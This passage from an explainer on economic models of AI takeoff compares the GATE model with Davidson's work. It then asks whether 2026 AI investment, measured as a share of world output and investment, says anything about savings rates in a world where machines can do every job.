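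Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared *GATE* with earlier models of AI progress, including Davidson's later work on how quickly AI might take off. As far as he could tell, *GATE* better represented how AI earns money through automation and how investors put that money into more chip factories. Davidson's 2021 argument describes the same loop, but *GATE* calculates the size of the investment within the model.

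### AI spending in 2026

Large technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI in 2026. That is on the order of 1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year, while the savings rates in the worked example start at 37%. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a June 2026 finding that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP. But a few firms can multiply their investment without the world saving more, because the people who lend to them or buy their shares might otherwise have paid for houses, roads or other companies' factories. In Erdil and Besiroglu's notation, such a boom raises f, the share of investment that goes to AI, and may leave s unchanged. The firms are also responding to the profits they expect from present and near-future AI, so their spending is weak evidence of how much households would save if machines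 could do every job and capital earned 65% a year.
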